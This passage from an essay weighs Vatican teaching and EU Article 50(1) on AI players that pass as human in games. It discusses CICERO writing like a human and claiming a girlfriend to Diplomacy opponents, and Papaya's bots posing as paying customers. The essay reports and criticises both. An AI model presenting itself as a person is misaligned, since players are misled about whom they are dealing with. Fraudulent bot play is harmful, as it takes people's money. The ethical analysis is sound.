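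The Italian text also describes the fault as representing AI as a person *in modo erroneo*, meaning wrongly or mistakenly. Only the second clause involves a dishonest purpose, so people could apparently breach the first through carelessness.

Nobody at Meta intended CICERO to send a message about being on the phone with a girlfriend, but a duty to avoid something includes taking precautions against it, and the team's precautions were weak. The Vatican accepts that AI "hallucination" can spread falsehoods unintentionally, and still asks everyone who produces or uses AI systems to commit to accuracy. By that standard, the team fell short of the first clause, on avoiding presenting AI as a person. The second clause, on fraud, does not apply because the researchers were not trying to defraud anyone.

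Papaya's conduct fits the second clause much better, since it passed bots off as customers while collecting entry fees. The judge found that those bots were not artificially intelligent, which would matter if paragraph 62 were a statute. It makes little moral difference, because what Papaya did was wrong under the older teaching on lies and gaming contracts, regardless of the technology.

### The argument from relationships

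Paragraph 62 concludes an argument about human relationships, and its footnote cites *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 Vatican declaration on human dignity, rather than a text on lying. The Vatican begins by claiming that humans are by nature made for communion with one another. They learn with and through other people and help each other find the truth by sharing what they think they have discovered. This requires an encounter between individuals who each have their own history.

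An AI system has no such history to share. The Vatican holds that AI can simulate an empathetic reply but cannot feel empathy, and that it remains "a tool, not a person". AI now imitates people so well that they can no longer assume they will know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Someone who mistakes the system for a person may offer it trust or sympathy that it cannot return. On this argument, they have lost something even if the mistake cost them no money.

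How much this matters depends on the game. AlphaGo's opponents exchanged moves with it for a few minutes and had little chance to form a relationship. CICERO's opponents spent up to two hours trying to win its cooperation, and it told one of them that it had a girlfriend. Papaya's customers, who lost the most money, played alone and dealt with the bots only by comparing scores. Their case is grave because of the fraud, and the argument from relationships hardly applies to it.

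The Vatican's own examples come from relationships, such as those between teachers and students, that are closer than those in an anonymous league. A defender of hidden players could therefore object, with some force, that people in such a league want a good game rather than communion. But people who choose a league over practising against software presumably want some human company, even if they never learn anyone's name.

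The Vatican is also concerned that children may learn from chatbots to treat human relationships as transactions. Labeling the bots would not remove that danger, because a child who plays mostly against bots that never resent a broken promise could pick up bad habits even while knowing that they are bots.

### The note's authority

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education jointly issued *Antiqua et Nova*. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, but it is the dicasteries' document. They dated it 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas.

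*Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, an article on ecumenism.net, contrasts this joint document with the encyclical, which has the full weight of the Church's social teaching. Catholics have reason to take both documents seriously, but the encyclical counts for more where the two differ in emphasis.

Paragraph 62 also belongs to a part of the note that the Vatican introduces as a non-exhaustive set of observations to "help provide an ethical orientation in practical situations". Near the end of the note, the Vatican asks people to evaluate each application of AI in its context. A Catholic game designer can therefore take a principle from the note, but not a ruling on cases its drafters never discussed.

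### Leo XIV on simulated communication

In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Church's 2026 World Day of Social Communications, Leo XIV (2026) observes that users scrolling through their feeds find it increasingly hard to tell other people from bots. He complains that automated agents influence public debates and personal choices in "less-than-transparent" ways. He grants that giving chatbots human traits can be entertaining, but calls it deceptive, especially for the most vulnerable.

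Two of Leo's requests could be relevant to games. He invites developers to be transparent about the design principles and moderation systems behind their models, to promote users' informed consent. This would help players understand how a negotiating bot works, but they still would not know which opponent is the bot. He also wants AI-generated content to be clearly marked and distinguished from human work. He makes this request while discussing the duties of media and communication companies, so it is weaker evidence of what he wants for board games. If it did apply to every message in a game, all of CICERO's messages would have needed a label.

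The USCCB's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026) reports that the message appeared on 24 January and that most dioceses were to mark the day on 17 May. A few days later, Leo XIV spoke in *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* (2026) of the damage done when chatbots "exploit our need for human relationships". He did not discuss disclosure, but said he hoped the coming encyclical would help people recover a sense of what it means to be human.

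Pope Leo signed *Magnifica humanitas* on 15 May, and the Vatican released it on 25 May, according to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*. In paragraph 100, he accepts that simulated communication can mislead people, but sees a greater danger that they may lose the desire for human connection.

This changes which uses of AI in games look most worrying. CICERO's opponents were deceived, but they had come to the league to play people, and nothing suggests that they wanted human company any less afterwards. A player who gives up a weekly game with friends because labelled bots are always available and never get upset has not been deceived, yet is closer to what Leo fears most. Deception is still a danger, though a lesser one in his ranking, but honest labelling cannot fully address his concern.

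### The strict reading

Read strictly, paragraph 62 forbids passing an AI off as human in any game, regardless of the stakes or what the players have agreed. The word "always" supports this, as does the separate clause on fraud, which would be unnecessary if the first clause covered only harmful deceptions. On this reading, the deception would be minor in a free game between willing adults, but people should still avoid it.

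The Vatican also insists that people judge an AI application's means as well as its ends, so researchers could not justify a false human persona simply by what they hoped to learn from it. A strict reader would therefore object to the personas in the recent Turing tests, even though the judges knew a machine was taking part.

Another difficulty is that players can consent only for themselves. The encyclical treats truth as a common good, and the Vatican warns in *Antiqua et Nova* that AI-generated falsehoods lead people to doubt what they see and hear. If convincing bots become common in online games, people will start to suspect human opponents too, even in games where everyone has refused to play bots. A strict reader can argue that volunteers for a blind match have no right to accept this loss of trust on other people's behalf.

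### The contextual reading

On the contextual reading, to misrepresent something is to give somebody a false picture of it. If all the players know that one opponent may be a machine and have agreed not to learn which, nobody has given them a false picture of who is playing. Their agreement prevents a misrepresentation rather than excusing one, much as Austriaco thinks the rules of Balderdash prevent a made-up definition from being a lie.

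The sentence about using AI "to deceive" supports this reading. If the word covered every deception, the makers of a clearly labelled poker bot would do wrong each time it bluffed. That would be an odd position for the Vatican, since Catholic moralists have generally accepted bluffing by human players. The sentence makes more sense if it excludes deceptions that are part of a game and that the players have accepted. A reader who considers context there has little reason to ignore it in the preceding sentence.

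Earlier in the note, the Vatican objects that the Turing test reduces intelligence to the performance of certain intellectual tasks, but it does not object to a machine imitating a person before a judge who knows the setup. This is only modest evidence that the Vatican would accept such imitation, because the passage is about the meaning of intelligence, not honesty.

An announced blind match probably does little to spread distrust among outsiders, because it confines the uncertainty to people who have chosen it. Secret bots do much more damage, since they give everyone on a site a reason to wonder whether past opponents were human.

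The contextual reading is better for blind matches, mainly because it is hard to say who has been misled under the strict reading. But the players' agreement covers a machine's claims to be human only if they accepted those claims too. The agreement may also weaken over a long game, if a lonely player becomes attached to an opponent and stops considering that it might be artificial.

The strict reading rules out the CICERO trial, and the contextual reading does not justify it either, because the players had not agreed to play without knowing whether an opponent was a human or an AI.

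### Whether silence misrepresents

The Vatican seems to distinguish misrepresenting AI from staying silent about it. In discussing education and research, it writes that the use of AI "should always be transparent and never misrepresented". The demand for transparency would add nothing if silence were already a misrepresentation. The Italian verb in paragraph 62, *rappresentare*, also suggests actively presenting the AI as a person. This fits Aquinas, who allowed people to leave things unsaid but not to give false signs.

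Failing to disclose that a player is an AI is therefore not misrepresentation in itself, but it can be in some settings. If a site's rules allow only human players, for example, anyone who enters a program there presents it as a person simply by entering it.

AlphaStar passes this test, and so does AlphaGo, apart from its profile. CICERO fails because it wrote like a human player throughout. Even without the girlfriend message, its conversation would have been more than silence about being an AI.

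Even where paragraph 62 does not apply, an AI player that does not disclose what it is may still owe its opponents the truth as a matter of justice, just as Aquinas held that a seller must tell buyers about a hidden fault in the goods.

### Church teaching and EU law

The two sets of rules are closer in purpose than their wording suggests. The European Commission wants disclosure to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI, but it also mentions human dignity and trust. Leo, in turn, speaks of informed consent. They differ over what is still needed after disclosure. Article 50(1) concerns whether people know they are dealing with a machine, while the Vatican is also concerned with how dealing with one affects their relationships.

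The Vatican's warning also applies to more people than Article 50(1), which binds only providers. It addresses developers, owners, operators, regulators and users. The Vatican holds that only human beings are moral agents and that people who use AI remain responsible for the power they delegate to it. A man who runs poker bots he bought is not bound by Article 50(1), but under paragraph 62 he commits a grave violation if he passes them off as people to take his opponents' money.

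The Church is stricter than EU law on research. EU law would probably let Meta repeat the CICERO trial without telling the players, under its exclusion for systems built solely for science. *Antiqua et Nova* contains no such exclusion, and the Vatican's call for transparency expressly covers education and research. That passage is more about fabricated information and students' work than about experiments on the public, so it does not settle every question about research methods. But a scientist who wanted to follow the note would have to justify the trial by more than its scientific purpose.

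EU law is stricter about consent, because a player's agreement is not among the exceptions to Article 50(1). Suppose a company sells a StarCraft program and tests it in silent matches against adults who have opted in, identifying it only afterwards. The contextual reading permits this because the players have agreed not to be told. Even the strict reading seems to permit it, because the program never presents itself as a person, but the company would still risk a fine under EU law.

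The positions reverse when the machine is obvious. A studio might design a character in a single-player game, whom everyone recognises as software, to tell players that she misses them, because lonely people then keep paying for the game. Article 50(1) would probably not require a label, and players would learn nothing from one. Leo XIV would still object, since he wants regulation to protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots, and those players may already be attached to her.
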